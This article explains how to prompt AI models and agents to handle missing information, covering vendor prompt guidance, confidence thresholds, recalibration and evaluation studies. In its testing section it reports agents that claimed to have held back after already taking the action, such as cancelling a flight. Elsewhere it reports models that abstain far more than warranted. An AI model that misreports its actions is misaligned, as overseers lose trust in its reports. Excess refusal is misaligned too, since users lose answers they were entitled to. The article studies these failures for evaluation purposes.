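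The prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to its successor, is closer to the cost rule: "Make reasonable, reversible assumptions to carry work forward and state them". The GPT-5 prompt already had the agent document its assumptions, so the important addition is "reversible". OpenAI now gives four reasons to stop for clarification: a significant change in the task's scope, a concrete obstacle, a decision the user must make, and an irreversible or destructive action. Developers can also make questions less disruptive by adding a tool that lets the model ask the user something and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

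OpenAI's advice about questions changed at least partly because its models had different habits. The GPT-5.2 block was meant to reduce overconfident answers, while the GPT-6 prompts were for a model that asked questions more often than some users wanted. A prompt that corrects one model's habit can overcorrect the next, so a developer who changes models should check whether the old block still helps.

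### When persistence fills in the blanks

An instruction to persist can also undo an instruction to report missing information. Suppose a developer puts the GPT-5 persistence block in the system prompt of an agent that completes security questionnaires, and the employee tells the agent to write "The document does not state this" where necessary. If the document doesn't name the cipher, the employee's instruction is to report the gap in the encryption row, but the developer's is to make the most reasonable deduction and keep going. The agent may then write "AES-256", because it is a reasonable deduction and makes the row look more finished.

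The conflict arises because the block treats every uncertainty as a choice the agent can make. The agent can choose the cipher for the company's own software, but not the one the supplier uses. Documenting the assumption afterwards helps only if the employee reads the note.

OpenAI warned in its GPT-5 guide that contradictory instructions could harm the model more than others, because it uses its reasoning to try to reconcile them. The guide's example is a medical scheduling assistant. One instruction forbids it to book an appointment without the patient's recorded consent, and another tells it to assign urgent patients the earliest slot without contacting them.

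Other conflicts are easier to miss. One of the GPT-6 prompts forbids "unsolicited warnings" about hypothetical risks. The manager never asked about recovery, and losing the key is a hypothetical risk, so an agent that follows the prompt might leave out the most important thing it found. Replies that flag a gap are often partial answers, but the prompt about reversible assumptions in the GPT-6.2 guide also discourages the model from giving a partial answer or second-guessing itself if it can find any way to proceed.

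These are predictions from the wording, not measured effects. Developers can guard against them by limiting what the instruction to persist applies to:

> Keep working and make reasonable choices about how to do the task. Do not make up facts. If the document does not answer a question, "not stated" is a complete answer. Always tell me about a missing detail that could cause data loss, even if I did not ask.

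### Guidance from Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lets the developer choose how much initiative Claude takes, and offers two opposing blocks of prompt text. With one, Claude infers the most useful action when the request is unclear, and uses its tools to find missing details instead of guessing. With the other, it sticks to research and recommendations until the user clearly asks for a change. Neither solves the manager's problem, because "Store these customer records encrypted" is a clear request for action that lacks a recovery plan.

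Anthropic recommends a separate block for Claude Opus 4.6 that is more useful here. It encourages local, reversible actions such as editing files, and requires confirmation for actions that are destructive, hard to reverse or visible to other people. The actions it lists as needing confirmation include deleting files, dropping database tables and posting a comment, which someone may read before the agent can remove it.

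For payments, Anthropic recommends a stricter prompt block under which Claude prepares a payment but never sends it, even if a person says they have approved it. It notes that this text guides the model but doesn't enforce anything, and advises developers to have a person approve each use of any tool that can move money. Similarly, withholding permission to delete the original customer records would protect them from deletion by the agent, however it interprets the prompt.

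Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* includes an instruction for the model to pause only for a destructive or irreversible action, a real change of scope, or input that only the user can provide. For unattended work, it has a longer prompt with a notice that nobody can answer questions during the task and an instruction to proceed with reversible actions that follow from the request.

OpenAI, a competitor, currently gives almost the same reasons for stopping. Both companies' lists are clearest about irreversible actions and least clear about choices that can be reversed but take a lot of work to undo. An agent could treat the location of the key as a decision for the user, or as an assumption that would take an hour to correct. The wording for the coding task mentions the keys explicitly to remove that doubt.

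For Gemini 3, Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends that the person writing the prompt explain any ambiguous terms or parameters in it. This is the easiest solution when the writer knows what is ambiguous. Google also has a strict prompt for answering from supplied material, which forbids the model to assume or infer anything. It would suit the security questionnaire but would stop a coding agent from working, because the agent has to make dozens of small assumptions to write a program.

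According to Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5*, when a prompt is too vague, Claude often falls back on industry best practices that may not fit the task. Industry practice is a good guide for choosing the cipher, but the agent can't use it to work out which two people at this company should hold the spare key.

### Can models find the missing detail?

All of this advice depends on the model knowing what to ask. Models often recognise that a question is ambiguous but don't say so, and even a model that is willing to ask may ask about the wrong thing.

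*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested this with problems that lacked exactly one necessary fact. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the task is to find how many she has now. The model had to choose the useful question from a list, in this case how many eggs she had at first. Harder problems involved chains of logical rules about a person, or the shortest way to rearrange a stack of blocks given only part of the starting position.

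| Type of problem | Average number of options | Right question chosen by o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, as equations | 3.5 | 98.0% |
| School mathematics, in words | 3.5 | 91.3% |
| Logic | 37.9 | 49.9% |
| Planning | 46.0 | 42.3% |

The longer lists explain some of the difference, but most of the hard problems could be solved. A simple search program that explored possibilities up to ten steps deep found the right question in 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems.

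Weak reasoning doesn't fully explain the failures either. Li and colleagues looked separately at the logic problems each model could solve once it had the missing fact. The models chose the right question hardly any more often on these than on the full set. On the equivalent planning problems, the best result was still only 54%. A model that can use a fact may therefore still be unable to work out that it needs it.

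The models also rarely admitted uncertainty. They could answer "not sure" on a set of planning problems, 41.8% of which lacked a necessary fact. GPT-4o did so on 0.7% of the problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 4.6%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

Real requests often lack several details. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (August 2026), by Huang, Zhang and colleagues at Harvard's Zitnik Lab and Google DeepMind, extended the test to problems with up to four missing facts. It used 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge, and the models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

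The number of missing facts is the smallest number that would settle the answer in every case. Suppose a model has to identify an animal that can swim, and the candidates are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Having gills distinguishes the shark from the rest, laying eggs distinguishes the penguin and turtle from the dolphin, and having feathers distinguishes the penguin from the turtle. The problem therefore lacks three facts, although asking about gills first would be enough if the animal were a shark.

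In most of the tests, the model could ask a question, receive the answer, and then either ask another or give its final answer. Huang and colleagues recorded whether the model had gathered enough information separately from whether its final answer was right. The distinction matters because a model can guess correctly. On an earlier medical test, a 30-billion-parameter model got roughly 60–70% of cases right from the incomplete information alone.

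The models labelled fewer than 1% of the incomplete logic problems as complete, but they underestimated how much was missing. When a problem lacked two facts, their estimates were too low more than four times as often as too high. No model identified the exact set of missing facts in more than 40% of these problems, or in more than 20% of those that lacked three. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only modestly.

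For the coding task, this suggests that the agent might ask where to keep the key, get an answer and start work without asking about recovery. A prompt that only told it to ask if anything was unclear would not prevent this, because the agent would already have followed that instruction by asking about the key.

A poor first question did little harm if the model kept looking. On the logic problems, 12 of 14 models gathered enough information almost as often when only their second question was useful as when their first was, within five percentage points. The more facts were missing, the more success depended on how many turns the model took. The helpful kind of persistence was continuing to ask questions, which the GPT-5 block discouraged.

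In logic and gene regulation problems, models also did better when they could spread a fixed number of questions over several turns instead of asking them all at once. But in some mathematics problems, a limit of one question per turn led models to stop early and guess. In medical problems based on diagnostic guidelines, where one finding determines what to ask next, models that asked in the wrong order gave less accurate answers even when they eventually obtained every necessary fact.

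This complicates the advice to put all the questions in one message. Each extra round costs the manager time, but some questions only make sense after an earlier answer. If the manager chooses a key management service, for instance, the agent needs to know who can restore a key that somebody deletes from it. A reasonable compromise is to ask the independent questions together and allow for a second round:

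> Before you start, list every decision you need from me. After I answer, check whether my answers raise a new question about the keys or recovery. If they do, ask it before you continue.

Telling a model to ask questions can also make it perform worse. *MEDIQ*, published in 2024, turned medical exam questions into conversations with a simulated patient. Simply prompting the leading models of the time to ask questions made their clinical reasoning worse. Adding a separate step, which estimated the model's confidence and decided whether it should ask more, improved diagnostic accuracy by 20.3%, though accuracy was still lower than when the model had all the information from the start. A developer could copy this separation by having the agent list the open decisions in one call and do the work in another.

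None of these experiments tests the cost rule. Huang and colleagues give every question the same cost and suggest studying unequal costs in future work, so their results can't show whether a model with time for only one question would ask the manager about recovery or about the cipher.

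## Stating a confidence threshold or a penalty for errors

Sometimes a model has to answer from memory, and neither a document nor the user can fill the gap. Suppose the employee asks in which year the US government adopted AES as a standard. The model may have learned the date well, poorly or not at all, and the employee wants an answer only if it is likely to be right. One way to ask for that is to state a number:

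> Answer only if you are more than 75% confident that you are correct. Otherwise, reply "I don't know".

The number is a confidence threshold, which means the model should answer only if its probability of being correct is above that number. Models respond to instructions like this one, but in most experiments so far, offering another reply has made much more difference than stating the number.

### The arithmetic of a threshold

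A threshold only makes sense if errors cost something. OpenAI's 2025 preprint therefore pairs it with a scoring rule. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the threshold. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the average score for answering is

> *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

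Since 1 − *t* is positive, the result is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. Reinforced Hesitation starts from a penalty and uses the same rule to work out the threshold.

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. For 0.9, it is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points.

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Average score if 70% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
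| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The preprint misprints the penalty for a 75% confidence threshold as 2. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds, so anyone who copies the misprint gives the model conflicting rules for when it is between 67% and 75% sure.

A prompt writer can work out a threshold from the effects of right and wrong answers. If a right answer saves an employee 10 minutes of searching and a wrong one causes 30 minutes of corrections, the penalty for an error should be 3 times the credit for a right answer, which gives a threshold of 75%.

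The rule can also give credit for abstaining, with 1 point for a correct answer, *t* points for "I don't know" and nothing for an error. Answering then earns *p* on average and abstaining earns *t*, so the threshold is still *t*. Kalai and colleagues consider this version easier to understand.

Exams for people have long penalized errors. In an OpenAI preprint, Kalai and colleagues cite several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, and note that the instructions tell candidates how the scoring works. Earlier tests of hallucination mostly did not tell the model the penalty. Without that information, a model can't adjust, so one that guesses often does best under a small penalty and one that often declines to answer does best under a large one. If the prompt includes the scoring rule, a single model can do best at every threshold. Kalai and colleagues would therefore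 add stated rules to the well-known tests, whose right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing.

### Four leading models fall below zero

Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using SimpleQA questions and thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. In the 0.75 prompt, for example, they told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below 75%, and said that abstaining would count as 75% correct.

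With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose. At a threshold of 0.5, all four models scored above zero on the penalty scale, and higher than when the same penalty applied but was not stated. GPT-5's average rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

At 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four scored below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have beaten them. The average score per question is

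> share of questions answered × (accuracy on those questions − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

A negative score therefore means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct at the 0.75 threshold, or fewer than 90% at the 0.9 threshold. The models adjusted in the right direction but still gave too many wrong answers.

Stating that there is no penalty also changes behaviour. GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring. When the prompt told it never to abstain, it declined only 1.5% and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini under the same instruction. A model can evidently switch between guessing and declining, but following a particular confidence threshold is harder.

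### The permitted reply and the number

A model can abstain more for reasons unrelated to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of the threshold number from the effect of the surrounding words. The study tested four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3), each at three stages of training. The models answered 500 short factual questions under the rule from Kalai and colleagues' experiment. Half of the prompts added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

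| Average share of questions on which the models abstained | No threshold | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, even though it makes the penalty for an error nine times as large. Without the line, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

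The line both names a reply and restricts the format, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. Moon's results with other wordings suggest that naming the reply matters more.

| Wording | Abstention |
|---|---|
| The rule at 0.75, with the "I abstain" line | 91% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| Points for a correct answer and 0.75 points for "I don't know" | 35% |
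| A penalty of 3 points for an error | 24% |
| The rule at 0.75 alone | 20% |
| An instruction to answer only if more than 75% sure, and otherwise abstain | 10% |
| The rule at 0.75, with a request for a short reply | 9% |

The employee's instruction resembles the one that produced 10% abstention, except that it specifies the reply to give. Simply giving permission to say "I don't know", without stating any number, had over five times the effect.

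### Why more abstention isn't obedience

A model that follows a stated confidence threshold answers fewer questions as the threshold rises. It also never answers a question at 0.9 that it declined at 0.5, because an answer that is less than 50% likely to be right can't be more than 90% likely. A model that abstains on nine questions in ten whatever the threshold would appear to follow a strict rule if it were tested only at 0.75.

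Without the extra line, Moon's models made inconsistent choices of this kind on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version did so on 40%. Some of these reversals may be noise, and a different threshold may change a model's estimate of its chances of being right, but either would still be a problem for someone relying on the number.

With the extra line, the models made few such reversals, and the flat rate could be correct behavior. A model that judges nearly all its answers less than 50% likely to be right should abstain on them at all three thresholds. The final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5, and when Moon made it answer, it got only 32% of those questions right. But at the same threshold, a better estimate of confidence would have let the 12 models answer 46% of the questions on average, with 71% accuracy, so they were withholding many answers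 worth giving.

Abstention also had little room to rise above 93%, so Moon looked at other open models, including four that abstained on 38% to 66% of the questions with the line in place. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points.

To test whether the problem was that the models couldn't estimate their chances of being right, Moon gave them the probability. The prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer, a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%", and the scoring rule. The model only had to compare two numbers and choose whether to give the answer. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037.

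Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better on this comparison, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, the higher threshold raised their abstention by only about 3 points. Being able to compare two percentages in a prompt did not lead them to apply a threshold reliably to their own uncertainty.

Moon also trained OLMo 3 on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of the questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a threshold it hadn't seen in training. Another version, trained on four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but both models' caution was fragile. At 0.75, the two-threshold model answered 1% of the questions, and adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to at least 93%. A developer who adds a seemingly harmless line about style could lose the abstention without noticing.

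### Larger models respond in part

Moon's results cover models of up to 32 billion parameters. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found a clearer response in GPT-4o, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions. The model had to estimate its chance of being right without writing it down, then give the number of its answer if the estimate was above the threshold. Otherwise, it had to reply "5", meaning it would ask a better-informed model. The threshold ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10.

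Abstention rose with the threshold. The researchers had measured each model's confidence beforehand, from the probabilities it gave to the four options when it couldn't abstain. For GPT-4o, this confidence and the stated threshold had about equal influence on whether it abstained, so it was using both numbers that the rule requires. But when GPT-4o was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. A model following the rule would reach that point at a threshold of 80%.

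According to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions even at a threshold of 10%. A model choosing the most likely of four options must give that option at least a 25% chance, so GPT-4o should never have abstained at that threshold.

In an earlier part of the study, the prompt stated no threshold but warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, behaving roughly as if its threshold were 77%. Ordinary words can therefore make a model more cautious, but the person writing the prompt doesn't know in advance how cautious it will be.

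These results depended partly on the choice of prompt and models. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. They left a Llama model out of the analysis because it had rarely abstained in the earlier part of the study.

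The study did show that a model's confidence can cause it to answer or abstain. The researchers found the pattern of activity that distinguished Gemma's confident answers from its hesitant ones, then added or subtracted that pattern while the model ran. Gemma abstained 7.0% of the time when they increased its confidence the most and 66.5% of the time when they reduced it the most. So at least some models have a usable confidence signal, and the difficulty is getting them to compare it correctly with a threshold in the prompt.

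Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that penalties for errors had almost no effect on whether models answered. They gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and GSM8K. The penalty for an error ranged from a tenth of a point to 100 points, and the models also had to state their confidence. The models still answered nearly every question, much like those Mohamadi and colleagues tested.

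GPT-5-mini's decisions to answer or abstain often contradicted its own stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, its average stated confidence was 67% when the penalty was 10 points or more. Answering at a penalty of 10 requires confidence of at least 91%, so the model should usually have abstained. Only 26% of its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

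The contrast with GPT-4o may come as much from the prompts as from the models. Kumaran's team made abstaining a numbered choice and described it as asking for help. Wang's team mentioned abstaining in the scoring rule and then told the model to "provide your best answer". Moon's results suggest that such differences matter a great deal, but nobody has tried both prompts on the same models. The models in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier, so a newer one may follow the stated number better.

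### Moving the cut-off outside the model

If a model can report its confidence but doesn't act on it, software can apply the threshold instead. The model always gives its best answer, then estimates in a separate request the chance that the answer is correct. The software shows the user the answer if the estimate is above the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise.

Wang and colleagues calculated what this would have done to the models' scores. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 points or more, GPT-5-mini's average would have improved from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that divides each score by one plus the penalty. All ten models would have improved, but none would have reached zero, the score for always abstaining. The models' stated confidence was much too high. Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 89% and differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points.

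A developer can correct this by recalibrating the confidence score before applying the threshold. The developer collects questions with known answers, records the model's confidence in each of its own answers, and checks how often the model was right at each confidence level. If answers with a stated confidence of 90% are correct only 60% of the time, the software treats 90% as 60%, so a threshold of 75% would block them.

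Moon tested this with a score that doesn't require the model to write a number. The model is given a question and its own proposed answer and has to choose between "True" and "False", and the score is the probability it gives to "True". The table compares results for the recalibrated cut-off and the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 small models.

| Threshold | Questions answered, "I abstain" line | Questions answered, outside cut-off | Accuracy, "I abstain" line | Accuracy, outside cut-off |
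|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% |

Only the outside cut-off responds to the threshold. It has to, because raising a cut-off can never let more answers through. The gain was clear at a threshold of 0.5, where the models could answer over six times as many questions and still be right often enough. At 0.75, the difference in score was too small to establish which method was better. At 0.9, both methods scored almost the same as always abstaining.

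The recalibration here used known answers to questions from the same test, an advantage real users won't have. Moon also recalibrated on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied the result to PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure. At a threshold of 0.75, the software then let through 29% of the answers and scored below always abstaining. It also did worse than the "I abstain" line.

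The reverse transfer was safer. Scores recalibrated on PopQA were too cautious for TriviaQA, but still beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5. The likely reason for the difference is that answers scored at 80% are correct less often on questions about obscure subjects, where the model is wrong more often in general. A developer who recalibrates on easy questions will therefore let too many errors through on hard ones.

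### Training a separate judge

Recalibration changes what a score means, but it can't make the score better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried to improve the score itself. They had Qwen3-14B write four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, then trained a second copy of the model to judge which of the 8,000 answers were correct. The original model still wrote the answers, and the trained judge supplied the score for the cut-off.

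On 2,000 new TriviaQA questions, the researchers compared this judge with the original model's recalibrated "True" score, at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. With the judge, the share of questions answered rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, while the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. The judge had become better at recognising errors, since changing the threshold to let more answers through usually lets more errors through too. The automatic grading required an exact match with a listed answer, so it may have marked some correct answers wrong, but a partial check by people supported the result.

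The judge also did better than the original score on a second test, NQ-Open, but always abstaining would still have scored higher. Neither the judge nor its recalibration had used any NQ-Open questions. This is the same weakness that Moon found between TriviaQA and PopQA, and the extra training didn't remove it.

Terven and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the answering model itself to choose between giving an answer and saying "I don't know". Twelve training runs produced no consistent improvement, but each used only 504 questions, so they are weak evidence against the approach. Mohamadi and colleagues had more success with Reinforced Hesitation. In their work, separate models trained for high penalties did better than an outside cut-off.

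### What to write in the prompt

For questions about a document, such as the supplier's security document, telling the model to answer "not stated" whenever the document doesn't give the answer is better than setting a confidence threshold. Suppose nine out of ten suppliers use AES-256. A model could then be 90% confident in "AES-256", and a scoring rule with a 75% threshold would reward it for giving that answer even though the document doesn't support it.

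For questions the model answers from memory, the prompt should name the reply it may give instead of an answer:

> If you do not know the answer, or you would be guessing, reply "I don't know". If you know it, answer normally.

The last sentence is there because an offer to abstain can make a model far too cautious, as the "I abstain" line did with Moon's small models. Nobody has measured whether the last sentence is enough to prevent this, so the prompt writer should also test the prompt on questions the model can certainly answer.

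Adding a percentage threshold does no harm if it agrees with any penalty in the prompt, but the writer shouldn't assume that the model follows it. The writer can check quickly by asking the same 50 questions at thresholds of 50% and 90%. If the model answers about as many at 90% as at 50%, or answers questions at 90% that it declined at 50%, it isn't following the threshold.

When the level of confidence really matters, the developer should ask for it separately and let software apply the cut-off:

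> Here are a question and a proposed answer. How likely is it that the answer is correct? Reply with a number from 0 to 100 and nothing else.

The developer then needs questions with known answers, as similar as possible to those users will ask. At a threshold of 0.75, one version of OLMo 3 still scored below what it would get by always abstaining after recalibration with 100 such questions, but scored above it with 200. The developer should recalibrate again after changing the model or the kind of question.

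When no known answers are available, software can still ask the model each question twice and abstain if the replies disagree. When Kalai and colleagues combined this safeguard with prompts that stated the penalty, it improved the scores of all four leading models at every penalty they tried. It requires at least one extra request per question, and it won't catch a mistake that the model makes both times.

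## Testing whether the prompt works

One good reply about encryption shows that a prompt can work, but not how often it does, and the company may have hundreds of other suppliers' documents to check. A prompt that catches every missing fact may also lead the model to report gaps that don't exist. A useful test has to reveal both missed gaps and false ones, so the tester needs documents whose contents they already know.

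### Matched pairs

The easiest way to get documents with missing information is to delete it from complete ones. For example, the tester copies a document that contains the sentence "We encrypt all disks with AES-256" and deletes only that sentence from the copy. The model then gets the same prompt and question with each version, in separate conversations. It should answer "AES-256" for the original and report that the encryption method is missing from the copy.

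If a pair counts as a success only when both replies are right, a prompt can't do well by always producing the same kind of reply. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to 263 pairs of tasks for AI agents. One task in each pair is complete, and the other has a single change that means the agent should stop or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses passes no pairs. An agent that acts at random with probability *p* passes *p*(1 − *p*) of them on average, which is at most 25%.

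The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the complete tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the altered ones. Testers should also record results for the two halves of each pair separately. Claude Opus 4.7 passed almost as many pairs as Gemini, but it correctly stopped more often (79.0% against 65.4%) and correctly acted less often (76.5% against 90.5%).

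You can easily convert a multiple-choice test by taking away the right answer and letting the model decline to choose. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) offers "I abstain from answering" as an option on science questions and includes a second version of each question with a wrong answer in place of the right one. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) deleted the correct option from existing questions and told models they could reply "none". Eleven models still chose a wrong option, at rates from 12% to 97.5% depending on the model, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

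### Facts that survive a deletion

Deleting a sentence does not always remove the fact it states. If an appendix to the supplier's document also mentions AES-256, the edited copy still contains the fact, and the tester would count a correct answer as a fabrication.

In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) examined the effect of deleting a single example from each of 53 United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad puzzles. Each puzzle gives an average of 16 example phrases in an unfamiliar language, with English translations, and asks the solver to translate new phrases. The examples contain everything the solver needs. The researchers gave each example a Question Damage Score, which is the number of questions that depend on a word found in no other example.

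In a puzzle about Pali, for instance, only the third example contains *hoti*, meaning "is", and two questions can't be answered without it. In a puzzle about Abawiri, other examples contain everything in the third one, so the puzzle can still be solved if it is deleted. By this measure, 46 of the 53 puzzles had at least one necessary example. The other seven would still be solvable if any one example were deleted.

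The researchers made two copies of each puzzle. They deleted a random example from one and the example with the highest score from the other. They told three models to rely only on the examples and to write "N/A" for any question they couldn't answer. The table shows how many puzzles each model abstained on and, in brackets, how many of those it had answered in the original version.

| Model | Original puzzles | Random deletion | Targeted deletion |
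|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 (0 new) | 1 (0 new) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 2 (0 new) | 4 (2 new) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 15 (10 new) | 15 (11 new) |

Claude's results show why a test needs the original puzzles as well as the altered ones. Claude abstained 30 times on altered puzzles, but in nine of those cases it had also abstained on the complete version, so missing information may not explain those nine. The other 21 were split almost evenly between random and targeted deletions, so they did not clearly depend on whether an indispensable example was gone. This evidence is suggestive at best, because some random deletions probably removed a necessary word too, and the counts include puzzles for which a model returned nothing.

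The models also kept giving correct answers that the remaining examples did not seem to support. Gemini was given the answer key and judged whether each altered puzzle was still solvable. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, it scored at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70% to 90% after the deletion. The model may have memorised published puzzles, or worked out a missing word from related ones, which the damage score does not account for because it only compares whole words. Some improvements could also be chance, because each model tried each version only once.

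The same thing could happen with a well-known supplier that names its encryption method on its website. A model could answer "AES-256" from memory after the tester had deleted the sentence, and a grader using the original answer key would mark it correct. The grader should check whether the edited copy supports the answer. The tester can also make guesses easier to spot by changing the method in the complete version to a less common cipher, such as Camellia. After each deletion, the tester should search the copy for other mentions of the fact. A third version with an irrelevant sentence deleted would show whether the model reacts to any deletion.

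### False premises, incomplete requests and unseen cases

Deleting facts tests only one kind of gap. To test for false premises, the tester can ask "Why does the supplier use AES-128?" about a document that names AES-256, and again about one that names AES-128 and gives the reason. To test for incomplete requests, the tester can give a coding agent the instruction "Store these customer records encrypted", first with no further details and then with full instructions for the key and its recovery. The agent should ask about recovery in the first case and proceed with the work in the second.

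AI Evals FAQ's *How do we evaluate a model's ability to express uncertainty* (2025), a guide for developers, recommends roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, but places more weight on variety and difficulty than on the exact ratio. Real questions that earlier prompts handled badly are a good source of difficult cases.

The tester should use some of the cases while editing the prompt and leave the rest unseen until the end, because a sentence added to fix one failure may help only with the document where it occurred. All versions of a document should go in the same group, since a prompt tuned on one version has an advantage on the others. If the tester changes the prompt after looking at the unseen cases, the revised prompt should be tested on new ones.

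### Grading the replies

The grader has to decide whether the reply identifies the specific missing fact. These made-up replies to a document that doesn't name an encryption method show that cautious wording is a poor guide.

| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| "I can't be completely certain, but the supplier uses AES-256." | Fabrication. The hedge leaves the unsupported claim in place. |
| "The document contains limited information about security." | Missed gap. The employee still doesn't know what to ask. |
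| "The document doesn't name a method. Data at rest: AES-256." | Fabrication, with a note that the model noticed the gap. |
| "The document names no encryption method for stored data. It does cover backups and access control." | Flagged gap. |

Noting separately whether the model noticed the gap avoids the dispute over BullshitBench, whose grades combined noticing nonsense with rejecting it.

Hedged answers are common enough to distort a test. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared a system of five cooperating agents with a simple retrieval system on 100 questions about Korean policy reports, ten of them unanswerable, and classified each reply as a refusal, a hedge or an answer. In three runs, the five-agent system hedged on seven to nine of the ten unanswerable questions and never simply refused. The simple system refused all ten every time, but it also refused 18 or 19 of the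 90 answerable questions. In about half of those mistaken refusals, its search had found at least one relevant passage.

One unanswerable question was about a city's 2024 budget for an on-demand bus service. The five-agent system replied that the material did not include the figure, then gave the city's general bus subsidies for 2019 and 2020. Khoeurn and colleagues argue that such a hedge can mislead a reader as much as a confident error. That seems too strong when the reply labels the figures clearly, as this one did, but someone could still copy the wrong number into a report. This system's score would range from nearly perfect to very poor depending on whether a test counted every hedge as an abstention or as an answer.

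When testing an agent, the grader also needs a record of its actions. Liu and colleagues found 115 runs, 2.6% of those they classified, in which an agent claimed to have held back after already taking the action it should have avoided. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. A test of the encryption agent should therefore check that the original records still exist, whatever the agent reports.

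### Checking a model judge

Reading hundreds of replies takes time, so testers often have another model grade them. Such judges are most reliable when the categories are broad and clearly different. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), the judge matched human labels on all 200 replies it sorted into refusals and hallucinations, but on only 83% in another part of the study. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of invented code, the judge agreed with people on the outcome for 94% of 138 replies, but on the type of behaviour for only 67% of the 42 replies that both labelled hallucinations.

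Partial answers are especially hard to judge. When Khoeurn and colleagues' judge labelled whether replies to unanswerable questions abstained, it agreed with people in only 45 of 80 cases, while a fixed list of keywords agreed in 67. AbstentionBench's judge did better, with 88% accuracy on a labelled sample, but even that error rate could hide a small difference between two prompts.

A judge can also be biased against the wording that the prompt encourages. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers that people had marked correct. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of one set of correct answers without the phrases, but only 47.8% with them. The 70-billion-parameter version dropped only from 94.8% to 91.8%, and human judges did not show the bias. These judges are old, but a tester can check a newer one by adding a hedge to a few correct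 answers.

The judge should see only the document, the question and the reply. Khoeurn and colleagues had their judge grade the same 100 answers with and without a record of the system's internal checks. Five grades differed, and all five were higher with the record.

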